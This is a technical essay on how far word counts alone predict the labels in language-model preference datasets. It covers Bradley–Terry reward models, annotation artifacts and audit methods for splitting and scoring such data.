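# How much of human preference data can be predicted from word counts, and what that means for reward models

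## Preference pairs, reward models and word counts

Developers of language models collect judgements about text as preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two completions (a language model's responses to the prompt) and a label that marks one completion as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to give any prompt and completion a score, a single number meant to track how well the completion answers the prompt. In some of this data, though, the labels can be predicted to a fair extent from the completions' words alone, ignoring their order and the prompt.

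In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two poems that the same model wrote for a prompt requesting a short goldfish poem in which each sentence starts with g. The first begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow", and the second begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". Every line of the first poem starts with a g, which makes it the chosen one. The two poems share much of their vocabulary, including golden, scales, fins, world, endless, roam and home. A reader who saw the poems without the prompt would have little to go on except taste, and perhaps a suspicion about the repeated g.

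In other pairs, the chosen response is easier to predict from wording alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding surface patterns that predict the labels of a text dataset, found the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in a set of mathematics responses. Of the responses that contain it, 86% are labeled as chosen. The reported odds ratio of 22.7 implies a rate of roughly one in five for the rest. A reader could use the phrase to predict the label fairly well without seeing the problem or being able to do the mathematics.

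### How preference pairs come about

Labels traditionally come from paid human raters. Lambert describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a rater converses with the model and picks one of two replies. Raters often also mark how strongly they prefer the reply, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers usually discard the strength and keep only a binary label. Human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so many teams use a language model as the judge instead. For some datasets, a judge scores several completions to one prompt, and the builders pair the top-scoring completion with a randomly picked lower-scoring one. In mathematics, a program can label a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

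The completions can come from one model or from many. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says that rejected completions can come from the current model, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers, and warns that this choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If all the rejected completions are obviously bad, the reward model may learn little beyond coarse distinctions such as format.

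Models phrase things differently, which affects how well word counts predict preferences. When the chosen completions come mostly from one model and the rejected ones mostly from another, anything that distinguishes the two models' prose will predict the label, whether or not any rater cared about it. Two samples from a single model differ less in wording, so word counts are less predictive. The goldfish recipe still creates a difference in wording, because the builders generate the rejected poem from the prompt without its letter-g constraint, then pair both poems with the full prompt.

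The label is also relative. "Chosen" means only that a completion was judged better than the other one in its pair, so both may be wrong or both fine.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Once trained, the reward model scores completions in place of the raters. Developers then adjust a language model, called the policy, so that its completions score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. This training therefore pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score.

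The link between scores and labels is an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. Each completion has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write the strength of completion A under prompt x as exp(r(x, A)), where r is the score and can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

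The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with y⁺ the chosen completion and y⁻ the rejected one. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds about 0.13 to the total, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds about 2.13. In the usual implementation, as Lambert sets it out, r is a language model with a small linear layer on top. The text of the prompt and the completion goes in together, and the layer turns the model's final internal state into one number.

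The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It follows, as Zhao states in a proposition, that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves every preference probability unchanged. Suppose the score is the sum of a prompt term, a completion term and a term for how well the two fit together. The prompt term cancels within every pair, so the prompt can affect a predicted preference only through the fit term. The loss does not require the model to learn the fit term if the completion term already separates the pairs.

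Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, similarly split the reward into a "prompt-free" and a "prompt-related" part, and explain why ordinary training may neglect the prompt-related part. There are far more possible completions than any dataset can hold, so different records almost never contain the same ones. A model can therefore lower the loss by widening the score gap between the preferred and rejected completions in each pair, while ignoring the prompts. The dataset has no records with the same two completions, a different prompt and the opposite label to penalise this.

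### Tokens and the bag-of-words representation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A bag-of-words representation records how many times each token occurs in a text and discards the order. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a completion y becomes a list n(y) of 50,000 counts, nearly all of them zero. "First drain the tank, then open the valve" and "First open the valve, then drain the tank" have the same counts.

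A bag-of-words classifier gives each token a weight, positive if the token favours the chosen label and negative if it favours the rejected one. A completion's score is the sum of each token's count times its weight, written w · n(y). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted preference depends only on the weighted difference in counts, w · (n(y⁺) − n(y⁻)). Logistic regression on the differences in counts gives the weights.

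Adding the prompt's word counts to the classifier's input would not change its predictions. Both completions answer the same prompt, so its counts cancel in the subtraction, as does any other term that depends only on the prompt. To use the prompt, a linear model needs features that combine it with the completion, such as the number of words they share.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers suspected that a model could do well using only half of its input before there were reward models for chatbots. The best-known work on this, from 2018, concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The possible labels are entailment (it follows), contradiction (it cannot be true) and neutral (it might be true). To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset for the task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new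 sentence for each label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used counts of words and adjacent word pairs, which gave it slightly more information than a pure bag of words. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with premises from more varied text, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the same baseline.

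The reason was the way people write on request. When asked for a contradiction, workers negated something, so words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly predicted that label. When asked for an entailment, they generalised, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". The example in their instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors", which probably led some of them to do this. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so no single word covered much of the data.

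In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It clearly beat the most-common-label guess on six. The results varied a good deal with how the datasets came about:

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (workers wrote the hypotheses) | 69.0% | 34.3% |
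| MultiNLI (workers wrote the hypotheses; two development sets) | 55.5% and 55.2% | 35.5% and 35.2% |
| SPR (templates built from existing annotations) | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SICK (rules made the sentences, people labelled them) | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR (pronouns replaced with a right or wrong referent) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR the network outdid the best published result, 80.6%, from systems that had both sentences available. On SICK and DPR it gained nothing.

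To test whether full models, trained on both sentences, relied on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had got each item right. The strongest full model they tried scored 93.4% on the SNLI items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that the full models rely heavily on the cues. That is the natural interpretation, though the items the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

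*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers without access to the premise again did far better than guessing the most common label. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also transferred better to other language models' sentences than to the human-written ones in SNLI, which may suggest that the models share stylistic biases. Because most completions in current preference data are machine-written, these results are closer to the case of reward models than the 2018 results are.

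Success without the prompt is much less suspicious in preference data than success without the premise is in entailment data. Entailment is by definition a relation between two sentences, so success without the premise is a sign that something is wrong. Even there, Poliak and colleagues allow that a hypothesis-only model may draw on background knowledge about the world, which they count as a possibly legitimate part of understanding language. In preference data, a fluent, courteous, factually correct completion is better than a garbled and insulting one under almost any prompt, so a classifier can correctly pick it without seeing the prompt. A word-count classifier can therefore score highly on a sound dataset. Its high score may equally come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label is meant to measure.

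### Token-expressible and relational preferences

As a working definition, not an established one, a preference is **token-expressible** if one fixed set of token weights ranks the better completion higher whatever the prompt. That means a single w satisfies w · n(A) > w · n(B) whenever A is better than B, where n counts each token in a completion. A preference for longer answers fits exactly, because giving every token a weight of 1 makes the total equal the length. The "step by step" cue fits approximately, because weights on its tokens would correctly rank most, but not all, of the responses that contain the phrase.

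A preference is **relational** if it depends on how the completion fits the prompt, so that changing the prompt can reverse it. For example, if the instruction for the goldfish poems is changed to "start no sentence with the letter g", the second poem is better. Fixed token weights give each poem the same total under both instructions, so they must rank the pair wrongly under one of them. The same is true of any predictor that scores completions without the prompt, including neural networks of any size.

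*UNMASK* offers some support for the contrast. None of its candidate surface patterns separated chosen from rejected responses in a subset on following precise instructions, the same kind of task as the goldfish prompt. The paper does not settle whether the subset has no surface signal or has one that these patterns could not express.

A third kind of preference, between these two, depends on word order or coherence within the completion but not on the prompt. If the sentences of a clear explanation are shuffled, nearly everyone prefers the original, whatever the question was, but a bag-of-words classifier scores both versions the same because their word counts are identical. Another example is a completion whose working arrives at 40 but whose last line gives the answer as 14. A neural network that is given the completion without the prompt could learn to detect such faults. Its accuracy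 therefore reflects both token-expressible preferences and this middle kind, and its lead over the bag-of-words classifier gives a rough estimate of how much the middle kind contributes.

These definitions cover preferences over all prompts, but a dataset contains only some of them. If every prompt in a dataset carried the letter-g constraint, weights that favour words meeting it would rank nearly every pair correctly, and a relational preference would look token-expressible. Word counts alone cannot reveal this error, so detecting it requires tests that hold the completions fixed and vary the prompt.

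Some authors use "relational" in a different sense, for a preference that exists only in the comparison between two replies. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where no hand has a value of its own, and contrasts it with a value that each reply carries by itself, like a price tag. An earlier version of that paper claimed that a language model stores preference in the relational form. The current version withdraws the evidence, partly because it came from a linear classifier, which cannot distinguish the two possibilities. A linear score of the difference between two replies is always equal to the difference between their separate scores. A network that received both replies together beat one that scored them separately by 0.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4), a result Kirin counts as unresolved.

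The same distinction exists among reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a model pointwise if it scores one completion at a time and pairwise if it takes two and outputs the better one. Both kinds receive the prompt, and either could ignore it. The Bradley–Terry reward model and the bag-of-words classifier are both pointwise, but only the reward model can represent a relational preference like the one in the goldfish poems.

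## Fitting a word-count classifier to preference pairs

An auditor can measure how well word counts predict a dataset's preference labels by fitting a bag-of-words classifier on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest. The regression is standard and usually runs in minutes on an ordinary computer. Building, splitting and scoring the pairs correctly is harder, and a mistake in any of these steps can shift the measured accuracy by tens of percentage points.

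### The procedure

Set some pairs aside for testing and take the vocabulary from the remaining ones. For each training pair, count every vocabulary token in both completions and subtract the rejected counts from the chosen counts. This gives a difference vector d = n(y⁺) − n(y⁻), with a positive entry for each token that occurs more often in the chosen completion. Then find the weights w that minimise

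(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−w · dᵢ)) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²,

where N is the number of training pairs and i runs over them. The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss with w · n(y) as the score. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. To test the classifier, compute w · d for each held-out pair. A positive result means that the chosen completion got the higher score.

Suppose the fitted weights are +0.8 for "steps" and −1.2 for "sorry". In one held-out pair the chosen completion contains "steps" twice, the rejected one contains "sorry" once, and all other counts are equal. The difference vector has +2 for "steps" and −1 for "sorry", so

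w · d = 0.8 × 2 + (−1.2) × (−1) = 2.8,

and σ(2.8) is about 0.94. The classifier gives a 94% probability to the label that the annotator in fact assigned. The absence of "sorry" from the chosen completion accounts for 1.2 of the 2.8 points.

Many regression programs also fit an intercept, a constant added to w · d. It has to be left out here. Every row is a chosen completion minus a rejected one, so every row has the same label, and a large constant would fit them all whatever the words were. Without the constant, swapping the two completions exactly reverses the sign of w · d. Some programs return an error when every label is the same. Reversing the signs of a random half of the rows, along with their labels, avoids the error and leaves the loss unchanged.

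The penalty matters because a dataset can have as many distinct tokens as pairs. If a surname occurs in one chosen completion and nowhere else, raising its weight always lowers the training loss, so an unpenalised fit would raise the weight without limit. Auditors can choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on most of the training data, scoring the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each time. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of word-based classifiers for legal opinions, tried six penalty strengths this way. Accuracy climbed as the penalty weakened and then levelled off. A penalty ten times stronger than the best one lowered the paper's accuracy measure by only 0.001 to 0.003.

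Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it so that a pair counts 1 if the chosen completion scores higher, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. A classifier whose weights are all zero therefore gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

The method works with any features that describe one completion at a time. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) uses ratings from a prompted language model instead of word counts. The paper rescales each rating, subtracts one completion's ratings from the other's, and fits a logistic regression to the differences. As with word counts, the fitted weights can also score a single completion.

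### Why adding prompt words changes nothing

Adding the prompt's words to the classifier and looking for a rise in accuracy seems a natural test of whether the prompt matters, but in a linear model those words cancel, as noted earlier. Let m(x) be the token counts of the prompt and u a set of weights for them. The difference between the two completions' scores is

u · m(x) − u · m(x) + w · n(y⁺) − w · n(y⁻) = w · d.

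The loss therefore does not depend on u, and the penalty sets u to exactly zero. Adding prompt words would leave the accuracy unchanged even if every label depended on the prompt, so an unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the labels are independent of the prompt.

To let the prompt matter, add interactions, terms that multiply something about the prompt by something about the completion. The full set has a weight Bᵢⱼ for each combination of a prompt token i and a completion token j. The difference in scores is then

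Σⱼ (wⱼ + Σᵢ Bᵢⱼ mᵢ(x)) dⱼ.

The term in brackets is the weight of completion token j, which now depends on the prompt. In the goldfish example, the capitalized token "Golden" indicates that a line starts with g. Suppose it has a weight of +1, and its combination with the prompt word "no" has a weight of −2. Then "Golden" counts +1 under the original instruction but 1 − 2 = −1 under "start no sentence with the letter g", so the ranking of the two poems can reverse.

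A full set of interactions for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion weights, too many to estimate from any preference dataset. An auditor would instead add a few interactions, such as the shared-word count mentioned earlier, or completion length multiplied by an indicator for each type of task. If these don't improve the classifier's predictions, other interactions still might.

The cancellation holds only for comparisons within one prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied a setting where developers use reward scores to pick the best responses from a pool that spans many prompts. They subtracted from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves every within-prompt ranking and the pairwise accuracy unchanged. But the best-scoring 30% of the pool changed, and its average human rating for helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33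 points on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. A word-count classifier fitted to pairs has the same limitation, because its training data doesn't determine how its scores for different prompts compare.

### Choosing what to count

Raw counts are one way to turn a text into numbers, and other ways can rank the same pair differently. If a 100-token completion A contains "steps" twice and a 400-token completion B contains it four times, B has the higher raw count but A has the higher count per token.

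| Representation | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Share of all tokens | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Presence (1 if the token occurs) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| log(1 + count) | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 |

With a positive weight on "steps", raw counts favour B, shares favour A and presence favours neither. Log counts fall between raw counts and presence, because each repetition adds less than the one before. *Stop Removing Stopwords* uses log counts so that the longest legal opinions, some over 350,000 characters, do not outweigh the rest.

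The main difference between raw counts and shares is that raw counts include length. Shares always sum to one, so giving every token the same weight gives every completion the same score. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025), a study of how pair quality affects training, uses shares to compare the two sides of a dataset in which a stronger model wrote every chosen response and a weaker one wrote every rejected response. An emoji token and the asterisks that produce bold text and bullet points were much more frequent on the chosen side. Shares do not remove length completely, because a token that occurs exactly once in every completion, such as an end-of-text marker, has a share of one divided by the length. Such a token is best left out.

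Length can also be a separate feature. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an audit of human preferences between descriptions of the emotions in video clips, uses the two descriptions' character counts, their difference and the logarithm of their ratio. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regresses people's ratings on separate measures of response length, lists and headings, and refusal language, controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position. Ratings were 5.56 points higher per standard deviation of length and 1.93 points higher per standard deviation of lists and headings, two associations that a model with only a total word count could not have separated.

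The clearest design for an audit is probably to fit one model on length alone, one on shares alone and one on both. The gain from adding shares to length then measures what word choice contributes beyond the amount of text. With raw counts, adding a separate length column can change the fit through the penalty, even though length is already the sum of the counts. A weight of 0.01 on each of 50,000 token counts has the same effect as a single weight of 0.01 on length, but its penalty is 50,000 times as large.

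The penalty is also why TF-IDF affects the fit. This common weighting multiplies each token's count by a factor that is larger for tokens found in fewer texts. Without a penalty, the factor would make no difference to a linear model, because the fit could divide each weight by it. With a penalty, a rare token can have the same effect with a smaller weight, so it is penalized less. Some evidence suggests that frequent tokens matter less. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cut responses down to their frequent tokens and scored the fragments with an existing reward model, whose rankings agreed with the human labels only 51.7% of the time. But the fragments were incoherent text of a kind reward models do not normally score, and a classifier fitted to those same tokens might do better.

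Counting pairs of adjacent words captures a little information about word order. For example, only one of the two earlier sentences about the tank and the valve contains "first drain". *Stop Removing Stopwords* uses sequences of up to three words and keeps only the 150,000 most frequent features, which was nearly as accurate as keeping them all. Accuracy with word pairs included no longer measures token-expressible preference as defined earlier, so an auditor who wants both numbers should report the single-token accuracy first and the gain from word pairs separately.

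Default settings in text software often discard punctuation, one-letter words and very common words. These defaults would remove the asterisks that Huang and Goyal found, and might also remove "I", "not" and the line breaks that mark a list. A model's own tokeniser keeps them. The vocabulary and the TF-IDF factors should come from the training pairs alone.

The counts should cover only the completion, whichever representation is used. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose between two final replies to a conversation, stores the whole conversation with each reply. The shared text cancels when raw counts are subtracted, but with log counts or presence it changes how much the reply's words count. Suppose a word occurs three times in the conversation, once in the chosen reply and never in the rejected one. The raw difference is 4 − 3 = 1, the same as for the replies alone. The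 difference in log(1 + count) is 0.22 instead of 0.69, and the difference in presence is 0 instead of 1.

### Three errors in one preprint

Kirin's preprint (version 3, dated November 2026) is useful here because it documents its own mistakes. It tests whether hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text, predict which of two HH-RLHF replies a person preferred. The main classifier, which Kirin calls a probe, is almost the same as the one described above. It is a penalized logistic regression with no intercept, fitted to the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, but it uses averaged hidden states instead of token counts. A larger neural network, the evaluator, takes both replies as input and outputs one score for the pair.

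Version 1 reported an accuracy of 95.2% for the evaluator and 84.5% for the probe. In version 3 the figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

The evaluator's accuracy dropped because each pair is now scored in both orders. Version 1 trained the evaluator with the replies in random order but tested it with the chosen reply always first. Kirin reran that test and got 94.9%. With the chosen reply second, accuracy falls to 19.2%, and in 75.8% of pairs the evaluator favours whichever reply comes first. Let s(c, r) be the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) the score with it second. Half the difference, ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)], reflects the content of the replies, and half the sum, ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)], reflects their order. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part. Counting a pair as correct only if the content part is positive removes the order bias and gives an accuracy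 of 64.7%.

Version 1 included a check for order effects. It swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. The check missed a constant bias towards the first reply, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. Yang and colleagues found the same bias in their judge models, where training on a single order produced scores of 30.9 and 79.7 in the two test orders. In a bag-of-words classifier, this bias would be the intercept, so a classifier without an intercept cannot have it.

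The probe scored as high as 84.5% mostly because the data was not **split by pair**. Version 1 turned each pair into two rows, the difference vector and its negative, and assigned rows to the training and test sets at random. A probe that ranks a row correctly also ranks its negative correctly, so much of the test set repeated the training set. A second probe, which labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same pair, with most of the same text and the opposite label, and the probe tended to copy that label. After a split by pair, it labels 54.9% of replies correctly. A split can be checked by counting the pairs with rows in both sets, which must be zero.

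The remaining error lowered the probe's accuracy, and **keeping the ends of the conversations** fixed it. Version 2 split the data by pair but kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, and the two replies come at the end. Of 8,000 held-out pairs, the cut made 615 identical, and another 34 were identical from the start. The probe's score for these 649 pairs was exactly zero, and version 2 counted each one as an error. Giving half credit for ties raises its accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Keeping the last 384 tokens also gives 60.6%, or 61.5% when the probe uses only the states from the model's final pass over the text. Word counts have no length limit, but the networks an auditor compares them with usually do, and the comparison is fair only if both receive the same text.

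These errors also led to the claim, since withdrawn, that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. Version 1 based this claim on the gap between 84.5% for the difference probe and 21.75% for the single-reply probe. Splitting the data by row had distorted both numbers, and the first was an accuracy on pairs while the second was an accuracy on single replies. When both probes rank the same pairs, the gap is 0.7 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7).

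This is a single-author preprint about one model family and one dataset, and Kirin added several of the checks after finding the errors. An outside review of a draft also found that three of the four probe fits had stopped before converging, so the results depended on the number of processor threads. The corrected accuracy is in line with *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which reports about 60% accuracy for its linear probes. The case for the controls depends less on Kirin's numbers, because the mechanism behind each error is simple enough to check on any dataset.

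### Splitting by prompt and by source model

All pairs with the same prompt should go on the same side of the train-test split. Splitting by pair is enough when each prompt has only one pair, but many datasets have more. For example, four completions to one prompt make six pairs, and the best completion is the chosen one in three of them. If some of those three are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, the classifier can give positive weights to that completion's unusual words and score well on the test pairs because they contain the same completion.

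Several papers group their data by prompt or contest. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses a newspaper humour contest in which staff picked the winners from thousands of entries, and treats each week's contest as one unit. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trains a classifier to tell, without using the prompt, whether an answer came from a human or a model. It divides the prompts into five parts, trains on three, uses one to decide when to stop training and tests on the last, then rotates the parts. For its confidence intervals it resamples whole prompts, because several answers to one prompt are not independent evidence. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reward models on 22,561 pairs whose prompts occur in none of its other splits. It averages the results within each prompt before averaging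 across prompts, so that a prompt with many pairs has no extra influence.

Overlap can also occur between datasets. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that several widely used preference datasets share prompts with RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When the Skywork developers removed the overlapping data and retrained their models, the scores went up. Removing overlap can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an auditor can only learn the effect by removing the overlap.

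Splitting the data by prompt still leaves text from the same language models in both the training and test sets. Subtracting one completion's word counts from the other's cancels the effect of the prompt, but not the effect of which model wrote each completion when the two models differ. In Yang and colleagues' emotion-description data, every pair contrasts two models, and a TF-IDF classifier identified which of seven models had written a description with 99.5% accuracy. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that drawing completions from more than two models makes chosen and rejected completions harder to separate by such surface features, but only if the mix of models varies within each subject area, not just across the whole dataset.

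Holding out one model tests how far the weights depend on particular models. The classifier is trained without any pair in which that model wrote either completion, then tested on those pairs. Less training data can itself lower accuracy, so the comparison needs a second classifier trained on the same number of pairs with the model included. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses this design to detect machine-written text from six models. Leaving a model out did not make its text harder to detect, which suggests that the detectors relied on something the models had in common. The same result for preference pairs would be ambiguous, because the weights might reflect what annotators value or a style that several models share.

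A stricter test uses only pairs in which the same model wrote both completions. Any term that depends only on which model wrote a completion cancels, so accuracy above 50% must come from differences between two samples of that model's writing.

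## How much of the preference label the words recover

The accuracy of a word-count classifier is hard to interpret without a comparison. A classifier with 62% accuracy captures most of the available signal if a full reward model reaches 65% on the same pairs, but rather little if the reward model reaches 90%. An auditor therefore compares the classifier with weaker and stronger predictors: a rule that picks the longer completion, a classifier that uses a few hand-made features, a neural network that reads the completions without the prompt, and a full reward model.

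Published figures for this comparison are patchy. I found no accuracy for either a word-count classifier or a completion-only network on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, SHP (human-written responses with human preferences) or Chatbot Arena (visitors' votes between two models' replies). The table marks these gaps "not found", though someone may have measured them.

Most of the table comes from *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024), which tested simple rules and small reward models on four sets of labels. Two of the sets are HH-RLHF and MT-Bench, which has about 3,300 human judgements of responses from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The other two come from UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. One uses GPT-4's overall scores. Researchers at the company Argilla found those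 scores inconsistent and built the other from the average of GPT-4's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The 72% for HH-RLHF comes from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026). *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model for each of UltraFeedback's four qualities. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a ready-made reward model to check HelpSteer, a dataset about helpfulness. The only word-count figure is for headlines rather than chat data. It comes from *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), which predicts which of two headlines an audience favoured.

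| Dataset | Length rule | Word counts | Hand-made features | Completion-only network | Full reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52.4% | not found | 53.0% | not found | 59.5% to 72% |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 57.0% | not found | 56.6% | not found | 64.3% |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 67.4% | not found | 64.5% | not found | 71.6% |
| UltraFeedback, one quality at a time | – | not found | – | not found | 85% to 91% |
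| MT-Bench | 70.0% | not found | 67.8% | not found | 71.2% |
| HelpSteer | – | not found | – | not found | 70% to 80% |
| SHP, Chatbot Arena | – | not found | – | not found | – |
| Headlines | – | 69.4% | – | – | – |

The figures within a row are only roughly comparable. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured the length rule on their training pairs, counting only the 89% to 95% of pairs for which it gave a prediction. Counting the remaining pairs as half right would lower each figure by less than a point. Their reward-model figures (59.5%, 64.3%, 71.6% and 71.2%) are F1 scores on held-out pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is usually close to accuracy when the two answers are equally common.

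### Length and other simple rules

Length predicts almost nothing on HH-RLHF and a good deal on MT-Bench. The mix of models is a more likely explanation than the complexity of human judgements, since MT-Bench compares GPT-4 with weaker models. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that their rules helped more on GPT-4's labels than on HH-RLHF, and suggest that human judgements are too complex for simple rules to capture. But people also labelled MT-Bench, where the length rule does best.

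Accuracy also depends on how the labels were made. Both UltraFeedback versions draw on the same responses, but the length rule's accuracy is 57.0% when the labels come from overall scores and 67.4% when they come from averaged ratings. An auditor can't assume that an accuracy measured on one version of a dataset holds for another, even when the text is the same.

The combined features include reading ease, vocabulary variety, sentiment, how many numbers appear and some typical phrases. On HH-RLHF they also include lists of offensive, harmful and vulgar words. Each list is a bag-of-words classifier with a weight of −1 on every listed word and 0 on all others. The harmful-word rule decided only 4.4% of the pairs and was right on 57.8% of those. With half credit for the undecided pairs, its accuracy is 50.3%. A fitted classifier can beat this only by adding up small contributions from many words.

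The combination does no better than length alone on three of the four sets of labels. This may be a limit of the method. Each rule votes for one completion, so a lead of five words can count as much as a lead of five hundred, and the program that combines the votes estimates how reliable each rule is instead of fitting a preference model. A logistic regression on the same features might score higher, so the table's hand-made column is not an upper bound for such features.

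The measured gap between word counts and reward models also depends on training size. The HH-RLHF reward model reached 59.5% with 14,472 training pairs but 53.1% with 1,448, about the same as the rules. On UltraFeedback's averaged ratings, a reward model trained on 1,146 pairs scored 65.1%, slightly below the length rule. To measure what a reward model adds to word counts, an auditor should train both on the same pairs, preferably at several sizes.

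On MT-Bench, Hauptvogel and colleagues also used their rules to label new pairs of responses from two other models. Adding 16,522 of these to the 989 human-labelled training pairs raised the reward model's score on human labels from 71.2% to 78.2%. The 78.2% was the best of many runs on a test set of only 386 pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, adding labels based only on surface rules improved the score in every run.

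The human-labelled datasets have no figure comparable to the 85% to 91% in the table. Qi and colleagues trained and tested on GPT-4's ratings, and a model trained on one judge's labels can learn that judge's habits. Djuhera and colleagues used a ready-made reward model that had not been trained on those labels in this way, and it preferred the chosen response in only 70% to 80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. They suggest that some labels are arbitrary or distinguish between nearly identical responses.

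In the study of headlines, the classifier learned from 4,928 pairs and ranked 69.4% of 2,892 test pairs correctly (interval 67.7% to 71.1%). This suggests that a few thousand pairs can be enough to fit such a classifier. But it also counted pairs of adjacent words, and headlines are far shorter than chat replies, so the result doesn't provide an estimate for HH-RLHF.

### Scoring parts of a response

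*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, the September 2026 study whose frequent-token fragments came up earlier, tested which parts of the text carry the preference signal by deleting some of the text in held-out HH-RLHF pairs and checking whether a reward model still ranked each pair correctly. The reward model was PairRM, an existing neural network that compares two responses to a prompt, and the study did not train it further.

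The study counts a token as frequent if it makes up more than 0.2% of all response text. In HH-RLHF, 69 tokens are frequent, and they account for 55.1% of the text. Across datasets, the frequent tokens are mostly words such as "the" and "is", punctuation, line breaks and formatting marks. As a control, the study also deleted the same number of tokens at random.

| Text that PairRM scored | Agreement with the human label | Average score margin |
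|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Random tokens removed | 56.7% | 0.60 |
| Only frequent tokens kept | 51.7% | 0.09 |

The two middle rows are the most informative to compare because both delete about the same amount of text. Agreement is 4.7 points higher after deleting frequent tokens than after deleting random ones, so the rarer tokens carry more of the information PairRM uses. Without any frequent tokens, PairRM still scores 11.4 points above guessing, compared with 17.8 on the full text.

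The 61.4% does not belong in the word-count column, though, because PairRM reads the remaining tokens in their original order.

The same study measures single tokens more directly, on a version of UltraFeedback with responses from a Llama 3 model. A token's lean is its share of all chosen text minus its share of all rejected text, divided by the sum of the two shares. It ranges from −1, for a token found only in rejected responses, to +1, for one found only in chosen responses. The average absolute lean is about 0.14 for the rarer tokens and 0.013 for the frequent ones.

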